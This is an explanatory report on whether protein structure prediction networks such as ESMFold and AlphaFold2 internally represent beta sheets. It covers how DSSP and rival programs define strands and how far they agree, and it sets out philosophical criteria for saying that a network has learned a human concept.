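# Whether protein structure prediction networks learn human-defined features such as beta sheets

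## How structure prediction networks turn a sequence into a fold

Protein structure prediction networks are neural networks that take a protein's amino acid sequence and predict where its atoms sit once the chain has folded. The best known is AlphaFold2, from DeepMind. Others include ESMFold, from Meta AI, and the openly available OpenFold and Boltz-1. Biologists describe folded proteins using a few recurring shapes, such as the helix and the beta sheet, and researchers who examine the inside of these networks often report finding representations of the same shapes.

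*Two Stages of Folding* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of SWTWENGKWTWK (in one-letter code), a stretch of twelve amino acids inside a longer protein. In the folded protein, this stretch doubles back on itself so that its two halves lie side by side. If ESMFold predicts the shape correctly, a drawing program will show the two halves as a pair of flat arrows, the conventional sign for a beta sheet. But the network outputs only coordinates, and the drawing program adds the arrows. The same picture could come from a network in which some part of the internal state represents the sheet, or from one that computes only with distances and electric charges, so that the sheet appears only when somebody looks at the result. In the first case, the same part of the internal state should be active for sheets in other proteins.

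Whether a network has learned a human-defined feature is easier to check for proteins than for text. If a researcher labels a component of a chatbot "sarcasm", the only check is another person's judgement of which sentences are sarcastic. A beta sheet is defined by atomic positions, and the standard program DSSP identifies beta sheets in any set of coordinates from patterns of hydrogen bonds. The predicted structures can also be checked. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (2021), a perspective article, notes that structure prediction, unusually for a biological problem, has a well-defined objective, which is agreement with the experimental structure. Every two years, the CASP contest (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) measures that agreement on structures the contestants have not seen.

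### The parts of a folded protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common types. Biologists call each amino acid in the chain a residue. Every residue contributes the same few atoms to the backbone that runs the length of the chain: a nitrogen, a central carbon (written Cα) and a carbon with an oxygen attached. Types of residue differ in their side chain, the group of atoms attached to the central carbon. Side chains can be large or small, oily or water-attracting, positively or negatively charged, and these differences drive the folding.

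The backbone tends to form a few local shapes, together called secondary structure. In an alpha helix, it winds into a coil, and hydrogen bonds (weak attractions between an N–H group and an oxygen) link residues a few places apart on the chain. In a beta strand, the backbone is almost straight. A strand can't form these hydrogen bonds within itself, so it forms them with another strand alongside it. Two or more strands bonded this way make a beta sheet. The twelve residues above form the smallest version, a beta hairpin, in which a short loop connects two strands that run in opposite directions. Facing Cα atoms on the two strands are about 5.5 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre).

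A helix forms within one continuous stretch of the chain, while the strands of a sheet can come from distant parts of it. To place a sheet correctly, a network has to predict which stretches of the sequence end up next to each other.

### One sequence through ESMFold

Structure prediction networks do not simulate the physical process of folding, which takes milliseconds to seconds for most small proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold2 as a network that outputs the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures. The layers of such a network are steps in a computation that have no fixed relation to the stages of physical folding.

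ESMFold is the simplest of the networks to follow because it starts from a single sequence. Lin, Akin and colleagues (2023) describe its three components in *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*. The first is ESM-2, a protein language model, which fills in hidden residues much as a text model fills in missing words. ESM-2 replaces each letter of the sequence with a vector that depends on the residue's surroundings, so the hairpin's four tryptophans (W) get four different vectors. Each vector is 2,560 numbers long, according to the workshop paper *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold* (Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026). The next component takes a weighted mixture of ESM-2's many layers. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Structure, Not Sequence* that the last layer has a weight of 0.90.

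Next, the folding trunk, a stack of 48 blocks, refines two tables of numbers. The sequence representation holds a vector of 1,024 numbers for each residue, and the pair representation holds a vector of 128 numbers for each pair of residues. The sequence representation starts with the information from ESM-2. The pair representation starts with only an encoding of how far apart the two residues in each pair are along the chain, so any other information it holds about the protein must be added during the run.

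It arrives through a pathway that Lu and colleagues call seq2pair. For residues i and j, each block computes

φᵢⱼ = [uᵢ ⊙ vⱼ ; uᵢ − vⱼ]

and adds the result to the pair representation. Here uᵢ and vⱼ are linear projections of the two residues' vectors, ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry, and the semicolon joins the product and the difference into one longer vector. The product matters because its sign depends on whether the two entries agree. In the hairpin, a glutamate (E, negative) and a lysine (K, positive) stand on either side of the central N and G. If some entry of u and v tracks charge, this pair will leave a different mark from a pair of two lysines.

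Traffic also runs the other way, through pair2seq. The sequence representation updates itself by attention, an operation in which each residue takes in a weighted mix of information from all the others. The weights depend on a score for each pair,

Aᵢⱼ = ⟨qᵢ, kⱼ⟩ / √d + β(zᵢⱼ)

where qᵢ and kⱼ are projections of the two residues' vectors, d is their length, and β(zᵢⱼ) is a single number computed from the pair's entry zᵢⱼ. A high β makes residue i take in more from residue j. The pair representation can therefore steer which residues exchange information.

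Each block also applies what Jumper and colleagues call triangle updates to the pair representation, in both AlphaFold2 and ESMFold. If residue i is close to j, and j is close to k, then i cannot be far from k, and no three-dimensional structure can match a table of pairs that breaks this rule. The update for the pair (i, k) therefore uses the pairs (i, j) and (j, k) for all residues j.

After the last block, the structure module turns both tables into coordinates. In AlphaFold2's design, which ESMFold follows, each residue is a small rigid body with a position and an orientation. All residues start at the same point with the same orientation, and the module moves and rotates them over several rounds (eight in ESMFold). Neighboring residues don't have to stay attached during these rounds, so every part of the structure can move at once without the rest having to follow.

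ESMFold then runs the trunk again, a step called recycling. It carries over both representations and feeds the predicted structure back in as a table of distances sorted into bins. Recycling improves accuracy but makes the network harder to study, because geometry in an early block of a later pass may be left over from the previous pass. Lu and colleagues turned recycling off in their experiments to simplify the causal analysis, after finding that it made little difference for the short proteins they used.

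ESMFold's language model and trunk both contribute to its accuracy, so both are reasonable places to look for beta sheets. Lin and colleagues removed each part in turn from a smaller ESMFold with an eight-block trunk and scored the predictions by LDDT, a measure of how well local distances match the true ones (1 is perfect). On one test set, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.58 without the language model and to 0.66 without the trunk.

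### AlphaFold2, OpenFold and Boltz-1

AlphaFold2 takes a multiple sequence alignment as its main input and has no separate language model. The alignment stacks the protein's own sequence on top of related sequences from other organisms, with corresponding residues in the same column. It contains hints about the protein's shape. When two columns tend to change together during evolution, their residues are often in contact, because a change in one favours a compensating change in the other. AlphaFold2 can also take the known structures of a few related proteins as templates.

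AlphaFold2's trunk, the Evoformer, also has 48 blocks and a pair representation. It keeps a vector for each residue in each aligned sequence, instead of one per residue, and the protein's own row becomes the sequence representation for the structure module. Jumper and colleagues report that accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and improves little beyond about 100. ESMFold avoids the search for related sequences, which can take more than ten minutes per protein, but it is less accurate. On the CASP14 test proteins, Lin and colleagues report average TM-scores (overall agreement with the true fold, from 0 to 1) of 0.68 for ESMFold and 0.85 for AlphaFold2. On an easier set, the scores are 0.83 and 0.88.

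In an early attempt to look inside the trained network, Jumper and colleagues froze it and fitted a separate structure module to each of its 48 blocks to produce a full set of coordinates. With recycling, this gave 192 intermediate structures per protein. For LmrP, a bacterial transporter, the final structure appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a difficult SARS-CoV-2 protein, they describe the network as rearranging secondary structure elements for many layers before it settled. The experiment does not establish that the network handles strands as units, because each added structure module learned to produce a protein-like shape from whatever its block contained, and people then recognise helices and strands in those shapes.

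OpenFold is a faithful reimplementation of AlphaFold2, so this report treats them as one design. Boltz-1 is modelled on the next generation, AlphaFold 3. It also takes an alignment, but processes it in a short opening module before running 48 blocks of a trunk called the Pairformer. In ESMFold and OpenFold, the sequence and pair representations update each other in every block. In Boltz-1, the sequence representation updates the pair representation only in the opening module, and after that information passes only from pair to sequence. If the three networks treat hairpins alike, as Lu and colleagues argue, identical architectures cannot be the reason. All three do have a pair representation, which some newer designs, such as SimpleFold, lack.

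*ESMFold2*, a successor to ESMFold, also predicts the structures of DNA, RNA and small molecules. Its developers call it state of the art in its model card, but that is not an independent ranking. The detailed studies of folding trunks by Lu and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues examined the older ESMFold. Lu and colleagues also examined OpenFold and Boltz-1.

### What the training rewards

If a network were trained on the label "beta sheet", it would provide weak evidence about whether networks learn beta sheets on their own. We therefore need to know what these networks are trained to predict.

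ESM-2 learns from sequences alone. Lin and colleagues hide 15% of the residues in a sequence, and the model assigns a probability to each amino acid at each hidden position. The quantity that training reduces is

L = − Σ log p(xᵢ | visible residues)

summed over the hidden positions i. A confident right answer costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. Over the course of training the model sees about 65 million different sequences and no structures. A convenient summary of its skill is perplexity, roughly the number of amino acids among which the model is still choosing at each position: 20 for blind guessing, 1 for certainty. The smallest ESM-2, with 8 million parameters, reaches 10.45, and the largest, with 15 billion, reaches 6.37. Whatever ESM-2 encodes about strands, it encodes because strands leave traces in sequences that help with this guessing game.

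AlphaFold2 learns from structures. Its main loss has the name frame-aligned point error. The training procedure lines up the predicted structure with the true one so that a single residue's position and orientation match, measures how far each atom then lies from where it should be, and caps the largest errors. It does the same with every other residue as the reference. Several smaller losses accompany this one:

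- a prediction of the distance between each pair of residues, which a single linear map has to produce from the final pair representation;
- the recovery of hidden entries in the alignment, much as in ESM-2;
- an estimate of the prediction's own accuracy at each residue (this becomes the confidence score pLDDT);
- the placement of side chains and, late in training, a penalty for physically impossible geometry.

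ESMFold's trunk and structure module train on the same losses, with about 325,000 experimental structures and a further 12 million that AlphaFold2 had predicted.

None of these objectives includes a term for helices, strands or sheets, though some other protein models do train on secondary-structure labels. There is also no separate term for the hydrogen bonds that hold a sheet together; Jumper and colleagues remark that AlphaFold2 builds them effectively "without a hydrogen bond score function". But every loss on coordinates rewards sheets indirectly, because correct coordinates contain correct sheets. One loss also trains the network to make distances recoverable from the final pair representation by a linear map, so finding a sheet there would be more informative than finding distances in linear form.

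### Features as directions

In interpretability research, a feature is a property of the input that a network encodes, and researchers usually look for it as a direction. ESMFold keeps a vector of 1,024 numbers for each residue, and a direction in the space of these vectors is another list of 1,024 numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a number for how far the residue's vector points in that direction. If this number is high for residues with some property and low for the rest, the network has a direction for that property.

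Charge makes a simple example. Lu and colleagues ran 200 proteins made of helices through each network, averaged the vectors of the positively charged residues (lysine, arginine and histidine) to get s̄₊, and averaged those of the negatively charged ones (aspartate and glutamate) to get s̄₋. The charge direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

v = (s̄₊ − s̄₋) / ‖s̄₊ − s̄₋‖

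The test used helical proteins so that the characteristic distances of hairpins would not affect the result. In all three networks, the charge direction separates positive from negative residues well throughout the trunk. This is modest evidence of learning, because charge follows from the type of amino acid, and any representation that preserves the type will allow the separation. The type alone does not determine whether a residue is in a strand, because the same amino acid can sit in a strand in one protein and in a helix in another.

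There is little reason to expect each property to have its own neuron, such as one of the 1,024 numbers that rises for strands and stays flat otherwise. The pathways described above begin by taking weighted sums of all the numbers in a vector, so they can read a property spread across many numbers as easily as one stored in a single number. There may also be too few neurons for every property to have its own. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Liu and colleagues trace to 2022 work by Elhage and others, networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

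For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron responds to all three features and the second to two of them, so neither represents a single feature. When only one feature is present, projecting the activations onto its direction gives 1, while projecting them onto either of the others gives −0.5, and the network can discard negative values. The scheme breaks down when several features are present together. If the second and third are both present, projecting onto either of their directions gives 0.5 instead of 1. Packing features this way works well only if they are rare enough that they seldom occur together, so methods for separating the features in a network's activations look for components that are mostly inactive.

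Being in a strand is a property of a single residue, so a direction for it could lie in the sequence representation. Being paired across a sheet is a relation between two residues, and the pair representation has a vector for each pair. Neither representation has a single vector for a whole sheet. Five strands side by side involve dozens of facing pairs, each with its own vector, so if ESMFold encodes the sheet as one object, it has to do so in a pattern spread over many of those vectors.

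## What counts as a beta sheet

Linus Pauling and Robert Corey predicted the beta sheet in 1951, nine years before the first protein structure, that of myoglobin, was solved at atomic resolution. They worked out which regular shapes a protein backbone could take, given its known bond lengths and angles, if its N–H groups and oxygens formed hydrogen bonds with one another. They arrived at the alpha helix and the pleated beta sheet, whose strands fold slightly at each Cα atom. Crystallography later showed that both shapes occur in almost all proteins (Chothia, Levitt and Richardson, 1977).

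Pauling and Corey's sheet is an ideal structure that repeats exactly. Real sheets twist and curve, their edges are ragged, and one strand sometimes has an extra residue that the next strand lacks. Anyone labeling a protein's strands has to decide how much irregularity to allow. In *Protein secondary structure assignment revisited*, Martin, Letellier and colleagues (2005) expect that experts given the same protein would assign its structure differently. Researchers began writing programs for the task in the 1970s, partly to make the labels reproducible. DSSP, which Wolfgang Kabsch and Chris Sander published in 1983, became the standard.

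DSSP also supplies many of the labels in research on neural networks. Lu and colleagues, for example, used it to choose the hairpins for their experiments and to decide whether an altered run of the network had produced a hairpin, so their results depend on how DSSP defines a strand.

### How DSSP finds a sheet

DSSP starts with hydrogen bonds. It assigns small electric charges to four backbone atoms: the carbon and oxygen of one residue (+0.42 and −0.42 of an electron's charge) and the nitrogen and hydrogen of another (−0.20 and +0.20). X-ray structures usually lack hydrogen atoms, so the program calculates where each one should be. The energy of the bond is then

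E = 27.9 × (1/r(ON) + 1/r(CH) − 1/r(OH) − 1/r(CN)) kcal/mol

where r(ON) is the distance in ångströms between the oxygen and the nitrogen, and so on for the other pairs. The constant 27.9 is 0.42 × 0.20 × 332, where 332 converts the units. The two positive terms are repulsions between like charges, and the two negative terms are attractions.

If E is below −0.5 kcal/mol, DSSP records a hydrogen bond. The manual of a DSSP-style program from UCSF repeats Kabsch and Sander's remark that a good hydrogen bond has an energy of about −3, so the cut-off is generous. Two examples show how generous. Suppose that the four atoms lie on a straight line, N–H···O=C, with 1.0 Å between N and H and 1.23 Å between O and C. With the nitrogen 2.9 Å from the oxygen, a typical distance for a hydrogen bond, the formula gives

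27.9 × (1/2.9 + 1/3.13 − 1/1.9 − 1/4.13) ≈ −2.9

With the nitrogen 5 Å away, it gives

27.9 × (1/5 + 1/5.23 − 1/4 − 1/6.23) ≈ −0.54

The second case meets the criterion, though few chemists would call it a hydrogen bond. Kabsch and Sander kept the criterion loose to allow for errors in the coordinates and for hydrogens shared between two oxygens. They could just as easily have programmed a cut-off of −1 kcal/mol, which would have lowered the limit for a straight bond from about 5.1 Å to about 4.1 Å.

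The next step is the bridge, a pair of residues that face each other on two strands. In antiparallel strands, residues i and j form a bridge if each one's N–H bonds to the other's oxygen. They also form a bridge if their neighbours make the bonds instead, with one bond between i − 1 and j + 1 and another between i + 1 and j − 1. The hairpin SWTWENGKWTWK needs both rules. If we number its residues from 1 to 12, the numbers of each facing pair add up to 13. In a regular hairpin of this kind, the glutamate at 5 and the lysine at 8 bond to each other directly, and so do the threonines at 3 and 10. The tryptophans at 4 and 9 have no backbone bond between them. They form a bridge only because the pairs on either side of them are bonded. (Parallel strands follow a different pattern, in which one residue of the pair bonds to both neighbours of the other.)

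Consecutive bridges of the same type form a ladder. The documentation from PDB-REDO, which now distributes DSSP, describes a ladder as two strands with the hydrogen bonds as rungs. Ladders that share residues form a sheet. In a sheet of three strands, the middle strand belongs to two ladders, so the outer strands are in the same sheet even though no hydrogen bonds connect them.

DSSP gives each residue a letter as its last step. A residue in a ladder gets E, and a residue in an isolated bridge gets B. H, G and I stand for three kinds of helix, T for a turn, S for a bend, and a blank for everything else. PDB-REDO describes the letter as a summary "intended to approximate crystallographers' intuition" and the bonds and bridges as the principal result. Most later work keeps only the letter.

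Researchers then usually merge the eight states into three. Martin and colleagues count H, G and I as helix, E and B as strand, and the rest as coil. The drawing program described in *SSDraw*, however, shows a strand only where at least three E or B labels occur in a row. The viewer ChimeraX also requires at least three residues by default, because isolated bridges would interfere with its search for sheets. Both programs therefore draw an isolated bridge as a loop, although Martin and colleagues count it as a strand.

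### How far the programs agree

STRIDE, a program from 1995, also looks for hydrogen bonds, but it uses a different energy function and takes the backbone angles φ and ψ into account. These measure how far the chain twists on either side of each Cα atom, and residues in strands tend to have values in a particular range. Other programs rely on geometry. PSEA uses only the positions of the Cα atoms. KAKSI, which Martin and colleagues developed, uses distances between Cα atoms together with φ and ψ. *Secondary structure assignment that accurately reflects physical and evolutionary characteristics* (Cubellis, Cailliez and Lovell, 2005) introduced SEGNO, which recognises a strand from its angles and the alternating orientation of its peptide bonds. SEGNO checks for hydrogen bonds only when it joins the strands into sheets.

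Martin and colleagues reduced every program's output to helix, strand and coil, then compared the programs on 689 high-resolution structures. Cubellis and colleagues made a similar comparison on 500 structures.

| Programs compared | Residues with the same label | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DSSP and STRIDE | 95.4% | Martin and colleagues |
| KAKSI and STRIDE | 83.5% | Martin and colleagues |
| KAKSI and PSEA | 81.5% | Martin and colleagues |
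| KAKSI and XTLSSTR | 78.3% | Martin and colleagues |
| SEGNO and STRIDE | 84.1% | Cubellis and colleagues |
| SEGNO and DSSP | 82.4% | Cubellis and colleagues |
| DSSP and STRIDE | 81.0% | Cubellis and colleagues |

XTLSSTR's developers meant it to assign structure the way a person does by eye. It agrees least with the other methods, and it differs from KAKSI mainly in how it assigns sheets.

The two figures for DSSP and STRIDE are hard to reconcile. *Prediction of structural features and application to outer membrane protein identification* gives a separate figure of 94.7%, close to the higher one. The lower figure may come from using more categories, because disagreements only about the type of helix disappear when all helices count as one state. For three states, about 95% looks like the better estimate of agreement between these two programs, and about 80% for programs that use different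 criteria.

Most of the disagreement about strands is at their ends. *A New Secondary Structure Assignment Algorithm Using Cα Backbone Fragments* (2016) reports that every program in its comparison except STRIDE differs more from DSSP at the ends of strands than at the ends of helices. PSEA, KAKSI and SEGNO tend to add one or two residues at each end, while two other programs tend to remove one or two. These differences are large relative to the length of a strand, which is typically five to seven residues according to reference tables from the International Union of Crystallography. A strand of six residues in DSSP could have eight in one program and four in another. Martin and colleagues found 5,403 cases in which one KAKSI strand corresponded to one STRIDE strand, and the two had the same length in only 26% of them.

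Programs also disagree about irregularities inside a strand. At a beta bulge, one strand has an extra residue that pushes the chain outwards, and in the most common type a residue there has angles close to those of a helix. DSSP has a rule that lets a ladder continue across a bulge, but SEGNO's limits on ψ exclude a residue with helix-like angles, so its strand would stop there. Strong curvature can also cause disagreement. *Spliceosomal Sm core assembly*, a study of structures predicted by AlphaFold 3, reports that DSSP labelled the curved strands of the Sm proteins as continuous, while the built-in algorithm in the viewer PyMOL put short loops inside them, even though both programs used the same coordinates.

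Isolated bridges are simpler. STRIDE reports many strands that are one residue long, and KAKSI and PSEA never report a strand shorter than three.

DSSP has changed over time, though hardly in its treatment of sheets. A rewrite around 2009 added the assignment of π-helices, a rare, wide type of helix. DSSP 4, described in full in *DSSP 4* (Hekkelman, Alvarez Salmoral and colleagues, 2025), adds a ninth category, the κ-helix or polyproline helix. This extended, left-handed helix has no regular pattern of backbone hydrogen bonds, so the program finds it by its backbone angles. The documentation of pdbrust, an independent implementation, gives the range as φ = −75° ± 29° and ψ = 145° ± 29°, for at least two consecutive residues that would otherwise be coil. This range partly overlaps the one SEGNO accepts for strands, so an unpaired stretch with φ near −90° and ψ near 140° could be a κ-helix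 in DSSP 4 and an isolated beta strand in SEGNO.

### What disagreement means for a match

Suppose that a researcher reads helix, strand or coil from a network's activations and compares the result with two programs. Wherever the programs give different labels, the readout can match at most one of them. If the programs agree on a fraction c of residues, and the readout matches the first on a fraction a and the second on a fraction b, then

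a + b ≤ 1 + c

For SEGNO and DSSP, c is 0.824, so no readout can score above 91.2% against both. For DSSP and STRIDE, c is 0.954 and the limit is 97.7%. A score of 90% against DSSP is higher than SEGNO or KAKSI would get, so it means something different from 90% on a task where everyone accepts the same answers.

The inequality doesn't limit how closely a feature can match a single program. A network could in principle reproduce DSSP's labels exactly, since DSSP computes them from the coordinates. But ESMFold and AlphaFold2 aren't trained with the cut-off of −0.5, so a feature that matched DSSP on all the disputed residues would need an explanation. This makes those residues useful test items.

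A protein's secondary structure can also vary between experimental structures. Heinzinger and Rost, in *Artificial Intelligence Learns Protein Prediction*, put the agreement in secondary structure at about 92% between alternative experimental structures of the same protein and about 88% between proteins with similar sequences. A network that receives only a sequence cannot determine which experimental structure a researcher will use for the labels.

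Percent agreement over all residues also overstates agreement on strands. DSSP labels only about a fifth of residues as strand, so a feature that never responds would agree with it on roughly 80% of residues. If two programs each label 20% of residues as strand and disagree about 5% of all residues, their overall agreement is 95%, but each labels as strand only 87.5% of the residues that the other does.

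### A strand needs a partner

Deleting residues 7 to 12 from the hairpin's coordinates and rerunning DSSP removes the E label from the residues in the first strand, although none of their atoms has moved. DSSP identifies a strand by its bonds with another part of the chain, so the first strand no longer counts as one without its partner.

SEGNO separates the local shape of the chain from its place in a sheet. It recognises an extended stretch of at least three residues even outside a sheet, and calls it an isolated strand. Cubellis and colleagues found that isolated strands make up 4% of residues. These strands often occur where one protein binds to another, probably because their free N–H groups and oxygens are available to the other protein. Biologists may therefore use "strand" to mean either the local shape or the place in a sheet, though for most residues the two coincide.

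The definition of a beta sheet matters when a researcher finds a direction for "strand" in a network's vector for each residue. The direction might track whether the chain is extended, or whether the residue is paired with one on another strand. Isolated strands are uncommon, so either feature would match DSSP's labels fairly well, and a good score on ordinary proteins would not show which one the direction tracks.

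The full DSSP record also lists which residues are paired, information that the letter alone doesn't give. In the record for the bacterial protein 3KEW, residue 2 has the letter E and, in another column, the number of its bridge partner, 34. Residue 3 has partner 35. The numbers rise together, with a constant difference of 32, so the strands are parallel. In the hairpin, where the strands are antiparallel, the sum of the two numbers is constant, at 13. Course notes from Birkbeck describe these patterns on a plot that marks every pair of residues whose Cα atoms are close. Parallel strands appear as strips parallel to the diagonal, antiparallel strands as strips perpendicular to it, and helices as strips right beside it. The pair representation of a folding network has the same layout.

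A bridge involves one pair of residues, but membership of a sheet can depend on residues much further away. If the middle strand of three loses its bonds to one outer strand, the two outer strands no longer share a sheet, even though the other outer strand's bonds have not changed. To represent that two residues belong to the same sheet, a network would have to combine information along a chain of ladders. It could place every atom correctly without doing so, because each strand only needs to be in the right position relative to its surroundings.

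### A natural kind or a useful cut

Philosophers call a category a natural kind if it marks a division that exists regardless of anyone's interests. The chemical elements are the usual example. If beta sheets are also a natural kind, which biologists discovered, a network that learns about proteins might learn the category too. There is less reason to expect this if biologists invented the category.

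The best argument that beta sheets are a natural kind comes from physics. Cubellis and colleagues point out that the backbone has to pass through the interior of the protein, where there is little water to bond with. Leaving its N–H groups and oxygens unbonded there would make the protein much less stable. The alpha helix and the beta sheet are the only two repeating arrangements of the backbone that let these groups bond without atoms colliding. This explains how Pauling and Corey could predict both before anyone had seen them. The idea that sheets are a natural kind also fits their chemistry, since amino acids whose side chains branch close to the backbone, such as valine and isoleucine, are more common in strands than elsewhere.

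Definitions of a beta sheet can also be compared by how well they help with other tasks. If the category were arbitrary, no definition should do better than another. Cubellis and colleagues used labels from SEGNO and DSSP to help align the sequences of related proteins, and checked the alignments against the known structures. SEGNO's labels gave the better alignment in 175 families and DSSP's in 110. This is only modest evidence that the category isn't arbitrary, because SEGNO's developers chose the test and DSSP still did better in 39% of families.

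Much of the opposing case comes from the same paper, in which Cubellis and colleagues concede that secondary structure is to some extent "a human construction" and that arguments about its assignment tend to be circular. They set SEGNO's cut-offs by labelling structures by eye and adjusting the program until it matched. Martin and colleagues fitted KAKSI to the annotations in the Protein Data Bank, many of which DSSP had generated. Because people tuned the programs towards the same judgements, agreement between them is weaker evidence for a real category than it seems. Martin and colleagues also write that there are several legitimate ways to define secondary structure, and "no standard of truth" to test them against. The list of categories has also grown. DSSP had no letter for polyproline helices until version 4, although Cubellis and colleagues estimate that they account for 3% of residues.

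A real category can have vague boundaries, so vagueness alone does not settle whether the beta sheet is one. Some of the vagueness may come from the protein itself. A 2002 version of DSSP replaced the single energy cut-off with several, and its graded labels correlated with how much the protein moves. A stronger objection is that the physical argument justifies only part of the textbook vocabulary. It explains why backbones pair up through regular hydrogen bonds, and it applies best to the middle of a ladder, where nearly all the programs agree. It does not determine where a strand ends, whether a bulge divides it in two, or whether an unpaired extended stretch should also be called a strand. A network could therefore respond to the pairing that Pauling and Corey predicted without having any feature that corresponds to DSSP's letter E.

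## What it means to say that a network has learned a human feature

If a network responded to paired strands but did not follow DSSP's cut-offs, some researchers would say it had learned beta sheets, and others would say it had learned something similar. Part of the disagreement would be about words. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) distinguishes two senses of "represents": standing for something in the world, and doing a certain job inside a system. People who confuse the two can form unjustified beliefs about how reliable a model is.

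The sentence "ESMFold has learned beta sheets" can mean at least five things, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| | Claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The output contains sheets. | DSSP finds few sheets in the predicted coordinates, or finds them in the wrong places. |
| 2 | A researcher can decode sheets from the activations. | A probe finds the sheets in new proteins no better than a classifier that sees only the amino acids. |
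| 3 | Some component of the network's own code stands for sheets. | Every component that responds to sheets responds to only a few kinds of them, or mainly tracks something else, such as distance. |
| 4 | The network uses that component to fold the protein. | Removing the component leaves the predicted sheets as they were. |
| 5 | The component has the boundaries and the role of the human concept, and no rival description fits it better. | Another description, such as "extended stretch", better predicts when the component is active or what happens when somebody changes it. |

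A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from a network's activations. The researcher supplies the labels, so a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract. The network has its own way of dividing that information into components, such as directions in the activations.

### Three imaginary networks

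A network could store a protein's structure only as a table of distances between Cα atoms and compute the coordinates from that table. (It would also need a rule for choosing between a structure and its mirror image, which have the same distances.) Its output would contain sheets, and a probe could easily decode them from the table, because three steps along a strand cover about 10 Å, compared with about 5 Å in a helix. Paired strands also show up in the distances. In the hairpin SWTWENGKWTWK, for example, the pairs of residues whose numbers add up to 13 are all close together. But each entry in the table is a single distance, and none stands for a sheet. The network uses the distance between two strands in the same way as the distance between two helices.

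If a researcher blanked the entries that link the two halves of the hairpin in this network, the hairpin would fall apart only because she had deleted the distances that make it up. She could easily conclude, wrongly, that she had found the network's hairpin component. Blanking the entries between two neighbouring helices would separate the helices in the same way. This kind of mistake is plausible with AlphaFold2, because its training rewards it for making distances easy to read from the final pair representation.

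A network could have 200 strand detectors, each for a different family of proteins. One might be active on the strands of antibodies, and another on those of green fluorescent protein and its relatives. The network would use each detector to predict the structures of proteins in its family. A probe that added up all 200 outputs would recover the strands in these families almost perfectly, but no component would represent strands in general, and none of the detectors would respond to a protein from a new family.

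Suppose a network has 200 detectors, each of which responds only to strands in one of 200 equally common protein families. Each detector is right whenever it responds but covers only 0.5% of strand residues. A researcher who measures how much of each detector's activity falls on strands would report 200 perfect strand features, while one who measures what share of strand residues each detector covers would report none. This kind of mismatch, in which the network's feature covers only part of the human category, is called splitting.

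Something similar may happen in image classifiers. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) discusses network dissection, a method that compares the region of an image where a unit is active with the region where people have marked an object. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two regions cover. A score of 0.04 is enough to link a unit to a concept, and in one network up to 37 units are linked to "airplane". On the same measure, a detector that responded to every strand in one of 25 equally common families, and to nothing else, would score 0.04, so this threshold can't distinguish it from a detector for all strands.

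The third imaginary network has a single detector that responds to every extended stretch of chain, whether or not it is paired with another. If the detector responded only to DSSP's strands and to the 4% of residues that Cubellis and colleagues found in isolated strands, it would agree with DSSP on about 96% of residues, slightly more than STRIDE does. Removing it might well damage the predicted sheets, because predicting them depends on identifying which parts of the chain are extended. The first four claims could therefore hold, at least loosely, but the fifth would be false, because "extended stretch" describes the detector better than "strand in a sheet" does. This is an example of merging, in which a feature covers the human category and more.

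A feature can also partly overlap with the human category, so that each includes cases the other leaves out. For example, a detector that used backbone angles, as SEGNO does, would include unpaired stretches that DSSP leaves out, and would stop at some beta bulges that DSSP's strands continue through. A feature that fails to match one human definition may therefore match another quite well.

These mismatches are easy to miss if the test proteins include few cases that would reveal them. In Freiesleben's example from image networks, a direction fitted to "basketball" may track "orange" instead if basketballs are the only orange objects in the researcher's examples. In *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, Raez (2022) reviewed methods for finding concepts in hidden layers and concluded that our ability to identify these concepts is "severely limited".

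### Freiesleben's two conditions

Freiesleben thinks that machine learning researchers are too vague about what they mean by representing a concept, and proposes a definition that experiments can test. A part U of a model represents a learned concept C if

- U is active when the model receives instances of C;
- removing or changing U removes or changes the role that C plays in the prediction.

For example, a network represents addition in some part if that part is active whenever the network adds, and removing it stops the network from solving addition problems it could solve before. The part can be a variable, a parameter or a combination of these, so a direction in ESMFold's sequence representation would qualify.

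The conditions correspond roughly to claims 3 and 4, and a component can meet one without the other. In the follow-up to network dissection, removing units reduced accuracy on the relevant class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one case. Freiesleben takes this as evidence that the units do not represent the concepts. He also expects that removing all 37 airplane units would do little harm, but this is a guess. If the 37 units can compensate for one another, removing one at a time would have little effect even if the network relied heavily on the group.

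Removing units had clearer effects in an image generator. As researchers switched off more of the units they had linked to trees, the network produced pictures with fewer trees. A folding network may be more like the generator than the classifier, since it has to produce a whole structure and can't rely on a few distinctive cues. Freiesleben himself expects generative models to be more likely to represent concepts.

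*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) adopted the two conditions as a working test for features in Llama 3.1, an open language model. One feature, automatically labelled "references to coffee", was active on coffee and related words, but also on "coffin". Given the start of a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model normally continued with a coffin. With the feature strongly suppressed, the model used other words, such as "casket". Another feature, labelled as being about exposure to hazards and influential experiences, also responded to a photographer getting the right exposure, and suppressing it affected text about photography too.

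These are cases of merging, which the definition does not clearly exclude. Freiesleben's first condition requires a part to be active when the concept applies, but does not explicitly require it to be inactive otherwise. Taken literally, the conditions would allow the detector of extended stretches to count as representing strands. Freiesleben says elsewhere that having a concept includes being able to decide fairly competently whether it applies, which suggests a stricter reading. Even then, researchers have to compare "strand" with rival labels, because a part can be active for most strands and inactive for most non-strands while tracking something else.

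### Stand-ins for concepts

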